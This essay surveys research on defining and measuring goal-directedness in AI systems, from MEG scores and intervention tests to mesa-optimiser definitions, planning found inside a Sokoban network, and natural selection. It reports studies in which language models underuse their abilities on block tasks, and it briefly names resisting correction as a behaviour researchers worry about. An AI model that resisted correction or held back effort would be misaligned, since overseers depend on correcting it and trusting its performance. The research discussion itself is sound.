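A larger goal area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to, although the slight rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation. The scores in the right-hand column stay high because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts that policy better than the actual reward does. The method therefore selects a goal that nobody gave the agent. The search is also imperfect, because a network that had learned the actual reward would have scored 37.8 in the top row, but the search found nothing better than 34.3.

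MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. Nobody can calculate the score from recordings alone, because finding the most random policies requires trying out other behaviour in the same environment. The score also depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses as the target. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so measuring how far a language model pursues the text it writes would be pointless. This target is Shah's function again, and MEG avoids it only if the investigator leaves the actions out. Finally, the score depends on the situations the system meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

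### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, however, will probably charge a different price.

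They also use a mouse, this time on ice. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Here are its chances of getting the cheese, before and after two changes that an experimenter could make:

| Situation | Chance if it goes right | Chance if it goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
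| Mouse slips three-quarters of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to going left after either change, if it finds out about the change, for instance over many trials. The experimenter can also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, this suggests that it never cared about its position for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues proved that a series of such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best available policy.

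The result also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent.

Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. Suppose that engineers train a network to steer a toy car to a charging point, and then swap the left and right controls. The network will steer the wrong way if its weights are frozen, but it will learn to use the new controls if the engineers train it again. The training process therefore counts as an agent, whereas the frozen network in general doesn't. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents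 often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

This answer is less clear about training than it seems, because the actions whose effects changed were the network's. Gradient descent's actions are its changes to the weights, and it doesn't adapt if those have different effects. Suppose someone alters Flint's square-root program so that every step moves x by the right amount in the wrong direction. From a starting guess of 1, with a step size of 0.1, x goes to 0.6, then about 0.21, then about 0.04, and ends up at 0, the top of the hump between the two minima. The mouse on very slippery ice would learn to go the other way, but the program never does. Reversing every update in a neural network's training would raise the loss in the same way.

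But if someone changes the function and supplies the new slope, the program heads for the new minimum, and a ball does the same if someone digs the valley somewhere else. This counts as a change of policy if the policy is described as a rule that connects positions to movements, but not if it is described as a rule that connects slopes to movements. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the investigator includes.

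MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the paper's procedure requires someone to label certain variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as "mechanisms" but doesn't define the term. The procedure can find an agent in one drawing of a causal model but not in another drawing of the same model. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer. But they admit it has an advantage over MEG, because asking what a system would do in changed conditions may distinguish its real goal from one that merely fits its behaviour so far.

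Frozen language models are a harder case than the toy car, because an experimenter can tell them in words what has changed. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate mazes described in text. Rotating the maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly affect its performance. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key it needed. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs, even though its weights had not changed.

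The useless key did affect the model's behaviour, though. Three-quarters of its mistakes in those mazes were moves towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

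A frozen network, it seems, can pass the test only for changes that it can detect from its input. A defender of the original verdict could object that the network still follows one fixed rule, which takes a description of a maze and produces a move. But the same may be true of a person who hears that the controls have changed and immediately steers the other way.

### Ability and effort

A system may do badly because it isn't pursuing the goal very hard or because it isn't able to do better, and MEG gives it a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has in order to achieve the goal it has been given, and calculate it as

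(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if the result was poor. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues ran experiments with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically 10% of the block's height. To find out how well the model could measure, they separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of the size the model had made in that test to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

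For instance, suppose a random pair of blocks makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model with these measuring errors could build one of 17 cm. If the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

In a second task, the model had to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. A fourth task combined all of this with measuring. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Those models are well behind current ones.

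Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may not have fallen short at all. The clearest sign was that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor pair of towers anyway.

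Ability and effort did not always go together. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high, because they carried out their plans about as well as they did when that was all they had to do. GPT-4o carried out plans almost perfectly in isolation, but did no better than the others on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not enough to match its ability.

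Conversation length doesn't fully explain why the models do worse. Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through all the parts of a task in a single conversation, and the models usually did better than when they had to manage the task by themselves. It is harder to rule out that the developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short. If they did, a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a different goal quite effectively, which the score doesn't measure because it covers only the goal in the instructions.

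We also can't use the method to measure how far gradient descent pursues a goal. Flint's program has no abilities it could fail to use, because its starting guess and step size determine everything it does. Its result is always the best it could have achieved, so it would score 1 for any goal on which its result differed from chance.

### Mistakes or different goals

Everitt and colleagues start with a known goal and ask how hard a system pursues it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work out the goal itself by looking for the reward function that a person's recorded behaviour would maximise.

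More than one reward function usually fits the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two well-known reasons for this and add a more serious one. First, adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so this ambiguity is harmless. Second, different goals can lead to the same behaviour in one environment. A mouse that goes right may want the cheese or the corner where the cheese is. An experimenter can find out which by moving the cheese, provided the mouse always acts optimally.

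Armstrong and Mindermann also consider agents that make mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. Watching the agent in more environments or preferring simpler explanations won't necessarily show which reward it is pursuing.

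This could matter for a machine that is designed to help someone but has information only about their behaviour. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits all the observed behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

MEG avoids the problem by assuming a planner that makes mistakes at random and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This is a common assumption, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things. An observer who expected only random errors would mistake this for a real difference in what people wanted.

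Even random mistakes can make the measure misleading. In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues also tested agents that usually made the best move but sometimes moved at random. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the actual reward, compared with 26.1 for the best utility function the network found. This is probably because the agent moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas MEG models an agent that wants to avoid the cliff as more careful there.

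Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of knowing what someone wants. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions, not drawn from observing behaviour alone, about what people tend to want and how they go wrong. An AI system could use the same assumptions about people, but it is less clear that they would be right about a trained network, whose mistakes may be quite unlike a person's. Evidence of how a system makes its choices, beyond its behaviour, can also rule out some of the planners.

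### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there is a more fundamental problem than unknown mistakes. Several of their cases are variations on the mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so searching for it can't be distinguished from wandering at random. MEG gives every mouse a score of 0 in this case, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this makes them all equally goal-directed towards cheese. But one of them may really be searching, like the cat at the mousehole. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a score of 0 means only that there is no evidence of goal-directedness, since they already say that this doesn't show it is absent. The experimenter has to put the cheese back to get any evidence.

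In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse falls in, MEG gives 0 again. But if the investigator counts falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes, a mouse that always goes left can score 0.69. The scores differ only because the investigator has described the outcomes differently.

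Their most serious objection concerns how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or just to keep it from other mice. One can always add another condition to the goal and ask whether the mouse wants that too. An experiment can distinguish any two of these goals that lead to different behaviour, for example by adding a second piece of cheese, but no series of experiments can test them all. The problem also arises in practice, since the narrower goal got the higher score in CliffWorld.

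Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the causal model contains a loop, and the work required by known methods of solving such problems grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This limits what anyone can calculate, but there may still be a fact to discover.

They conclude that goal-directedness can't be considered an objective measure, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They still see some use in such scores, but want researchers to state their assumptions and to study how goal-directed behaviour arises when several agents interact in a simulation.

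The scores can still be called objective, because anyone who chooses the same variables and the same utility function will find that the first mouse scores 0.19, just as anyone who measures a train's speed from the platform gets the same answer. However, a speed measured from the platform can be converted by a simple rule into one measured from another train, while no such rule converts a mouse's score for reaching the cheese into its score for reaching the right-hand square. Each score objectively measures something very specific, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that none of them simply measures how goal-directed the mouse is.

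### Interfering with the system

Several works from 2026 propose tests that interfere with a system to see whether it keeps its goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari, the Functional Intentionality Test, which they based on American court cases and philosophical writing about intention. Part of the test grades how stable a system's goal is. At level 0, the system has no representation of a goal and only reacts. At level 1, it can restate its goal but is easy to redirect. At level 2, it keeps its goal within a single context or for a short time, and at level 3, it keeps it despite distractions or moderate disturbances.

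These levels may be useful for comparing AI assistants, but they combine the question of whether a system resists disturbance with the question of whether it represents a goal internally. A ball in a valley only reacts, which puts it at level 0, but it also returns to the bottom after a moderate push, as a system at level 3 would. Resisting disturbance doesn't show that anything inside the system represents the goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with a mechanism that stores a goal and keeps it stable.

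*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes what such interventions could look like for an AI agent that keeps responding compulsively. The cause might be habits that are too strong or goal-directed control that is too weak. If weak control is the cause, the agent should be about as insensitive after brief training as after long training, and it should do badly when asked which outcome each response earns. Silencing the pathway from cue directly to response shouldn't restore its sensitivity.

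According to the same work, the behavioural results alone may not distinguish between the explanations. Plenty of text describes how habits work, so a system trained on text might reproduce the pattern of a strong habit without having one. Silencing the pathway tests the explanation more directly, but the experimenter has to know where the pathway is.

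## Does having a goal depend on how the process works inside?

Two simulated mice could reach the cheese in every maze they are given and still work in different ways. One might follow the wall on its right. The other might explore each passage in turn, remember the dead ends and go back. Some authors think that whether a system has a goal depends on this kind of internal difference, and that behaviour is only evidence of what is happening inside, but they disagree about what has to happen there for the system to have a goal.

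### Searching with a stored objective

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that this is a "very mechanistic" definition, and contrasted it with Dennett's and Flint's approaches. In his and his co-authors' terms, a system's "purpose" is what something else has optimised it to do, and its "goal" is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap has only a purpose, as do most plants, which follow rules that evolution selected. Human beings also have goals, because they search for ways to get what they want.

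The definition offers a way to avoid the problem raised by Shah's function, which awards a point for whatever a system does. Hubinger and colleagues accept that every system has a "behavioural objective", the function an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of its behaviour. For a bottle cap, this may be the function that rewards behaving like a bottle cap. An optimiser also has an objective that its own search uses, which gives us a reason to prefer one of the many functions that fit its behaviour. A ball in a valley has no such objective, because nothing in the ball stores or uses a table of heights.

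Gradient descent is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimiser because it searches through possible weights and improves them. But Flint's square-root program, which uses gradient descent, never compares two candidates, because it uses its formula only to find the slope at its current point.

Programmers sometimes add a line search, which tries several step sizes and keeps the one that gives the lowest value. From a starting guess of 1, it might try these:

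| Step size | New x | (x² − 2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0016 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.31 |

This version clearly searches, since it scores four candidates and picks 1.4. With a step size of 0.1, the plain version also goes to 1.4, so someone who saw only the successive values of x couldn't tell at this step which program was running.

A defender of the plain version could say that calculating the slope already compares the possible directions. With a billion weights, a small step could go in endlessly many directions, and the gradient gives the direction of fastest fall without trying any of them. However, a ball released on a hillside also sets off in the steepest direction without trying others. If the program is an optimiser and the ball isn't, the reason must be the stored formula, and the requirement to search does little to distinguish them.

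The program that minimises the same function by algebra counts as an optimiser under this definition, though it did not under Flint's. It does a very short search, scoring the three points where the slope is zero and keeping one of the lowest.

Hubinger and colleagues care about search mainly because they expect a system that searches to push the world coherently in one direction. They call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

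### Selection and control

The AI researcher Abram Demski thinks the definition leaves out half of optimisation. His *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection processes from control processes. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and then try another. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt. Each turn the missile makes affects both the result and the turns it can still make.

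How an optimisation process works affects how one can measure it. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power compares an outcome with a random selection from all the possibilities. This comparison is fairly objective for a selection process, because the possibilities and the scoring function are both given. A guided missile takes only one path, so whoever measures it has to decide which other paths it could have taken and what it would have done without guidance. Its objective may also not be written down anywhere inside it.

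Demski points out that requiring an internal search excludes some impressive controllers. A plant, for example, achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent target stored inside it. A guided missile may even use a simple model of the world to track its target. If it steers by a fixed formula, it still has no goal by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, despite representing both the target and how to reach it. A chess program qualifies because it controls the game by searching through possible moves. Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" at some point before they search internally.

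Demski classes gradient descent as selection rather than control. It considers only small changes to the current weights, but the other settings remain available, and engineers will let it run for millions of steps if the final network is good. They would be much more wary of training a network live on a website, where a bad step would immediately affect users. Every step matters there, as it does for a controller, though the algorithm is the same. Demski suspects that the distinction may be better suited to classifying ways of analysing a system than to classifying systems, and admits that he is still somewhat confused about it.

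A related distinction is between selective and predictive optimisation. A population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic because the bacteria that happen to resist it survive, and none of them has to foresee anything. A hacker gets into a secure system partly by predicting what different actions would do. Selection keeps what worked before, whereas a predictor can respond sensibly to new conditions if its predictions are good.

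Some people argue that gradient descent is not selective, because it has no population of candidates and never accepts one candidate while rejecting another. Others reply that it selects among all possible small steps according to how much each would lower the loss.

If having a goal requires a model of the consequences of one's actions, gradient descent has at best a very limited one in the slope. A slope is arguably a kind of forecast, but it is accurate only for very small moves and gives no information about what lies beyond them. At x = 1, the function has the value 1 and the slope is −4, so a move of 0.4 should lower the function by 1.6, to −0.6. But the function is never negative, and its actual value at 1.4 is 0.0016. The program neither makes this forecast nor checks it. On the textbook curve x·cos(πx), gradient descent starting from 0 moves left into a shallow dip, although there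 is a much deeper one to the right.

### Playing well without looking ahead

A system can also choose good actions without modelling their consequences, if it has learned from enough solved examples. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, describes the difference in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each new situation as it arises, as a chess program does by exploring a tree of possible moves. An amortised optimiser has learned a function that goes straight from the situation to an answer. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over many later uses that each take little. According to the abstract of the *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, such methods learn to predict solutions and are many orders of magnitude faster than traditional methods on some problems.

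Square roots show what this speed can cost. Suppose someone knows that the square root of 1 is 1 and that the square root of 4 is 2, and draws a straight line between them:

√a ≈ 1 + (a − 1)/3

For a = 3, the line gives 1.67, which is close to the true value of 1.73. For a = 100, it gives 34 instead of 10. With 100 in place of the 2 in its formula and his step size of 0.001, Flint's program still reaches the right answer from a starting guess of 1. It takes many steps, whereas the line needs only one calculation.

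Millidge expects the same difference in AI systems. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can do things quite unlike anything it has done before. A chess program that searches needs only the rules, while an amortised player has to train on millions of games and may play badly in positions unlike those it learned from. Many systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo uses learned networks to guide its search, and people mostly act out of habit but can plan when a problem is new or important.

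In reinforcement learning, the usual example of amortised optimisation is a policy network, which takes in a situation and outputs an action. Marino, Piche and colleagues (2021) show in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that, under certain common training methods, such a network is an amortised optimiser in the technical sense. Training adjusts the network's weights rather than optimising the action for each situation separately. They add that the resulting actions can be worse than the best available.

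Millidge says that when a purely amortised agent acts, it repeats and extends behaviour that led to reward in training, and doesn't try to get reward. By the internal-search definition, a policy network of this kind has no goal even if it beats every human player at a game, and the optimising happened earlier, when gradient descent adjusted its weights. This result is awkward because an opponent can still predict the network's moves very well by supposing that it wants to win.

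But a network can learn to search if searching is the best way to get the answers right. Millidge thought this would be difficult for networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers without looping back, and easier for networks that can save information from one pass to use in the next. Nobody can tell from the training method alone whether a network has learned to search.

### A goal of its own

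Some philosophers and biologists would deny that even a chess program that searches has a goal of its own. Anything with a goal can fail, they argue, whereas we don't say that a planet has made a mistake, whatever its orbit. Something therefore has to set a standard by which a goal-directed system can do well or badly, and for a chess program the programmer set it.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, trace such standards to the way living things maintain themselves. An organism needs a constant supply of energy, which it uses to rebuild the structures that keep it alive. The heart is supposed to pump blood because the lungs, liver and veins depend on it for their upkeep, and it depends on them. This also determines how well each part ought to work at a given moment. For example, someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes ought to breathe faster.

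They extend this to behaviour. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, a little as a river deepens the bed that channels it. One habit alone is more like a parasite than a person, they say, but a large web of habits that depend on each other can have its own conditions for survival. An action can then succeed or fail according to whether it fits with the rest. They set three minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

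- The system starts an action that is identifiable by its relation to a goal.
- It adjusts to disturbances, or switches to another strategy, in relation to that goal.
- It ends the action in a meaningful way. It registers success and moves on, keeps trying, or gives up for a reason that makes sense given its other goals.

Barandiaran and Rama's test case is a well-known mistake that infants make. After finding a toy several times in place A, an infant watches someone hide it in place B but still reaches for A. They argue that the infant meets all three requirements, and that the mistake comes from poor coordination between its goals and its habits of reaching.

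Flint's program adjusts to disturbances, within limits, but it has trouble meeting the last requirement. It stops in the same way at √2 and at 0, and nothing in it registers the difference between success and failure. A check that x² is close to 2 would be easy to add, but Barandiaran and Rama would presumably still say that the standard was Flint's rather than the program's, because the program's survival doesn't depend on meeting it.

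López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, similarly note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep to a stable pattern, but the norms behind that stability have different origins. A user or designer gives the thermostat its function, while the parts of a cell have functions because they help to maintain the cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson call a system goal-directed if it tends to maintain the conditions for its own continued existence. They reserve "agency" for systems that can also adjust how they interact with their surroundings by anticipating what may happen. They don't treat internal purpose as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

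On this view, gradient descent has no goals, because it doesn't have to maintain itself. If the loss stops falling, the engineers may lose money, but the procedure is unaffected. A flame is a harder case, because it produces the heat that keeps it burning. Barandiaran and Rama reply that living things are more organised than such structures and also produce their own parts, but that makes the difference look like one of degree. It is also unclear why a goal should have to serve self-maintenance. People sometimes die for a cause, and it would be strange to say that the cause wasn't their goal. Including a person's web of habits in what they maintain may help, since someone can preserve a way of life at the expense of their body, but a person who dies preserves neither their body nor their habits.

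### What something was selected for

The main rival account is the selected-effect theory, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped to develop. On this theory, the standard comes from the past, because a trait's function is whatever it did that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals to survive. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because the noise didn't help. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so the theory explains how a trait can fail to perform its function.

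The same reasoning applies to neural networks. If training strengthened a group of neurons because they detected edges and this lowered the loss, then their function is to detect edges. A trained network could then have functions without maintaining itself or searching for anything. Gradient descent could also have a function, because people kept using it after it proved good at lowering losses.

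However, a heart has a function but doesn't aim at anything, so a supporter of this account still has to say what a goal requires beyond a function. The account also makes functions depend entirely on history. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained network, the copy would have no functions, though it would behave identically. Organisational theorists and supporters of the system-property theory avoid this problem because they look at how a system works now. For an engineer predicting what the network will do, its history matters only as evidence about its weights.

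### The case for behaviour

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Adam Shimi argues that focusing on structure can distract from what people care about, which is a range of behaviours, such as resisting correction or seeking things that are useful for many different goals. He argues that a structural definition would be useful only because systems with that structure behave in those ways, so researchers should clarify the behaviours first.

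Shimi allows that something may go on inside a system. He favours Dennett's intentional stance, in which observers freely ascribe beliefs and desires. He also thinks people will probably have to look inside a system to check whether it is goal-directed, because there may be no other practical way to find out what it would do.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the opposing view, with an analogy to honesty. Anyone who usually tells the truth is honest in the behavioural sense, but they are honest in the mechanistic sense only if they care about telling it. Similarly, a system is mechanistically goal-directed if it can be separated into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. In the post's example, a maze-solver may behave the same whether it uses rules of thumb or a systematic search.

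A comment published with the post objects that two such solvers wouldn't behave the same in every maze, only in the mazes somebody had tried. This seems right. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, beside walls that don't connect to the outer ones, the mouse that follows the wall on its right can go round forever, while the mouse that searches will find the cheese. An observer who had seen both succeed in a hundred ordinary mazes couldn't predict this from their record, but someone who knew how each mouse worked could predict it at once.

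The disagreement is therefore narrower than it seemed. Shimi can accept that a system's mechanism is evidence about how it would behave in untested situations, and his opponents can add that this evidence is indispensable. They still disagree about two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation. On Shimi's view there is no further question to ask about such a pair, whereas for Hubinger and colleagues one could be an optimiser and the other not. No experiment could settle this, and it would make no difference to anyone who only wanted to predict what the systems would do.

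### Looking for goals in the weights

If mechanism tells us how behaviour will extend to new conditions, researchers need some way to read it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise policies that come from pursuing a reward. They compared three ways of generating a policy:

1. Pick actions at random.
2. Assign a random reward to every state or transition, then find a policy that does well.
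3. Assign rewards to only a few of them, then find a policy that does well. Such rewards are called sparse, and earning them should take more foresight.

A policy counts as more goal-directed if a more demanding method is more likely to have produced it. If the two methods being compared are equally common in the training examples, and the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the more demanding one, the score is

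p / (1 − p)

A probability of 0.8, for instance, gives a score of 4.

The first experiments used 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Classifiers could tell policies that pursued a reward from random ones, and the best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state for ever. Reward-pursuing policies did this less often than random ones, and tended to pass through states from which they could reach many others. In these worlds, the classifiers couldn't reliably separate policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones.

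In a simulated taxi game with 500 states, a more elaborate classifier did learn to separate sparse from dense. Xu and Rivera then changed 70 to 80 of the actions in some taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier's ratings of these policies should have fallen but stayed roughly the same. They call their generalisation tests in this game inconclusive.

They also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematical problems. In some versions the loss covered every token (a word or part of a word), and in others it covered only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity for one set of problems could also tell the versions apart on another set. It placed the ten-token models between the one-token and every-token models, although its training data included none of them.

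This shows that the sparseness of the loss leaves a detectable trace, but it is much weaker evidence about goals. A model that gets feedback on one token per text isn't obviously more goal-directed than one that gets feedback on every token, and the classifier may have detected something as simple as how much the model had changed.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used another classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in weights, because very different weights can do the same job. They also doubt that a goal has to be entirely inside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese even if all it has in mind is something yellow.

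Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The weights completely determine what each network does, so they contained the information needed to identify its task. Someone could probably have identified the task just by running each network on a few examples from both tasks. The classifier's failure shows that a classifier can't easily read the task from a bare list of weights, but it doesn't rule out finding a goal by studying a network while it works.

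### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have had more success with networks trained on games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known case, Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and recovered the positions of all the pieces. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the positions themselves, but later researchers recovered the positions with simple probes by labelling squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

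An internal board isn't a goal, but researchers can use the same method to look for plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) applied it to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game and learned only from reward.

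For each square, the researchers trained a probe to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improved when the researchers made the network wait before moving. In some examples the network seemed to drop a blocked route and find a longer one.

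To test whether the routes mattered, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to finish. They edited the network's activity to mark the short way as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. They did this at each of the network's three layers, and compared the results with edits based on random probes:

| Layer edited | Player took the longer walk | Same, random edit | Player pushed the box the longer way | Same, random edit |
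|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They could read the plan from the network's channels, without probes. Each channel is a grid of numbers matching the board, and many channels stand for movement in one direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Some weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. Where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

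When the researchers repeatedly erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The researchers also used what they had learned to help the network solve a larger level. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

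This is good evidence that a network trained only by reward can look ahead, and it would satisfy anyone who thinks a goal requires a model of consequences. It is less clear whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It tries out routes and discards bad ones, which is a kind of search, but the researchers didn't find a separate objective function that scores finished plans. Bush and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports evidence of limited planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, over a single line of text.

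A brain may also pursue a goal without storing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings from mice in which cells tracked how far the animal had got through a task, whichever goal it was heading for. They suggest that a mouse can reach a goal by tracking its progress, without explicitly representing the goal.

The Sokoban networks do represent the targets, since some channels mark the targets' locations and routes grow backwards from them. But the edits Bush and colleagues made changed only the player's route, and in every successful case the boxes still ended up on the same targets. A more direct test for a represented goal would be to change the network's internal record of where a target is, without changing the board, and see whether the player pushed a box to the new square.

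## Does natural selection aim at fitness?

Biologists often describe natural selection as maximising fitness, which roughly means the number of offspring an individual leaves. But no designer wrote down an objective for natural selection, and researchers cannot look inside it for a stored target as they did with the Sokoban networks. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes ecology textbooks that take for granted the claim that selection maximises fitness. He adds that most population geneticists, who study mathematically how genes spread, doubt that anyone can justify it.

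### Wright's landscape

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement across a landscape. Each point is a possible genetic make-up of a population, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak, which may be only a local maximum, just as gradient descent moves downhill to a minimum that may be only local.

The picture works well in some simple cases. One human gene has a normal version, A, and a sickle version, S, and everyone carries two copies. People with one of each resist malaria, while people with two copies of S have sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that, where malaria is common, AS people have a fitness of 1, AA people 0.8 and SS people 0. If q is the fraction of all copies that are S, and people mate at random, mean fitness is

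W = 1 − 0.2(1 − q)² − q²

and in each generation

q_new = q + [q(1 − q) / 2W] × slope of W

This is the gradient descent rule with a plus sign and a varying step size. At q = 0.05 the slope is 0.28, so q rises to about 0.058. It keeps rising until it reaches 1/6, where the slope is zero and mean fitness peaks at about 0.83.

When either version of a gene is rare, the population takes only a tiny step, however steep the slope. With three or more versions, it usually doesn't take the steepest path on the map. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of Okasha's 2018 book, gives this as one reason that comparing selection to goal-directed choice is misleading. It isn't a strong reason by itself, because a different measure of distance can make almost any ascent the steepest one.

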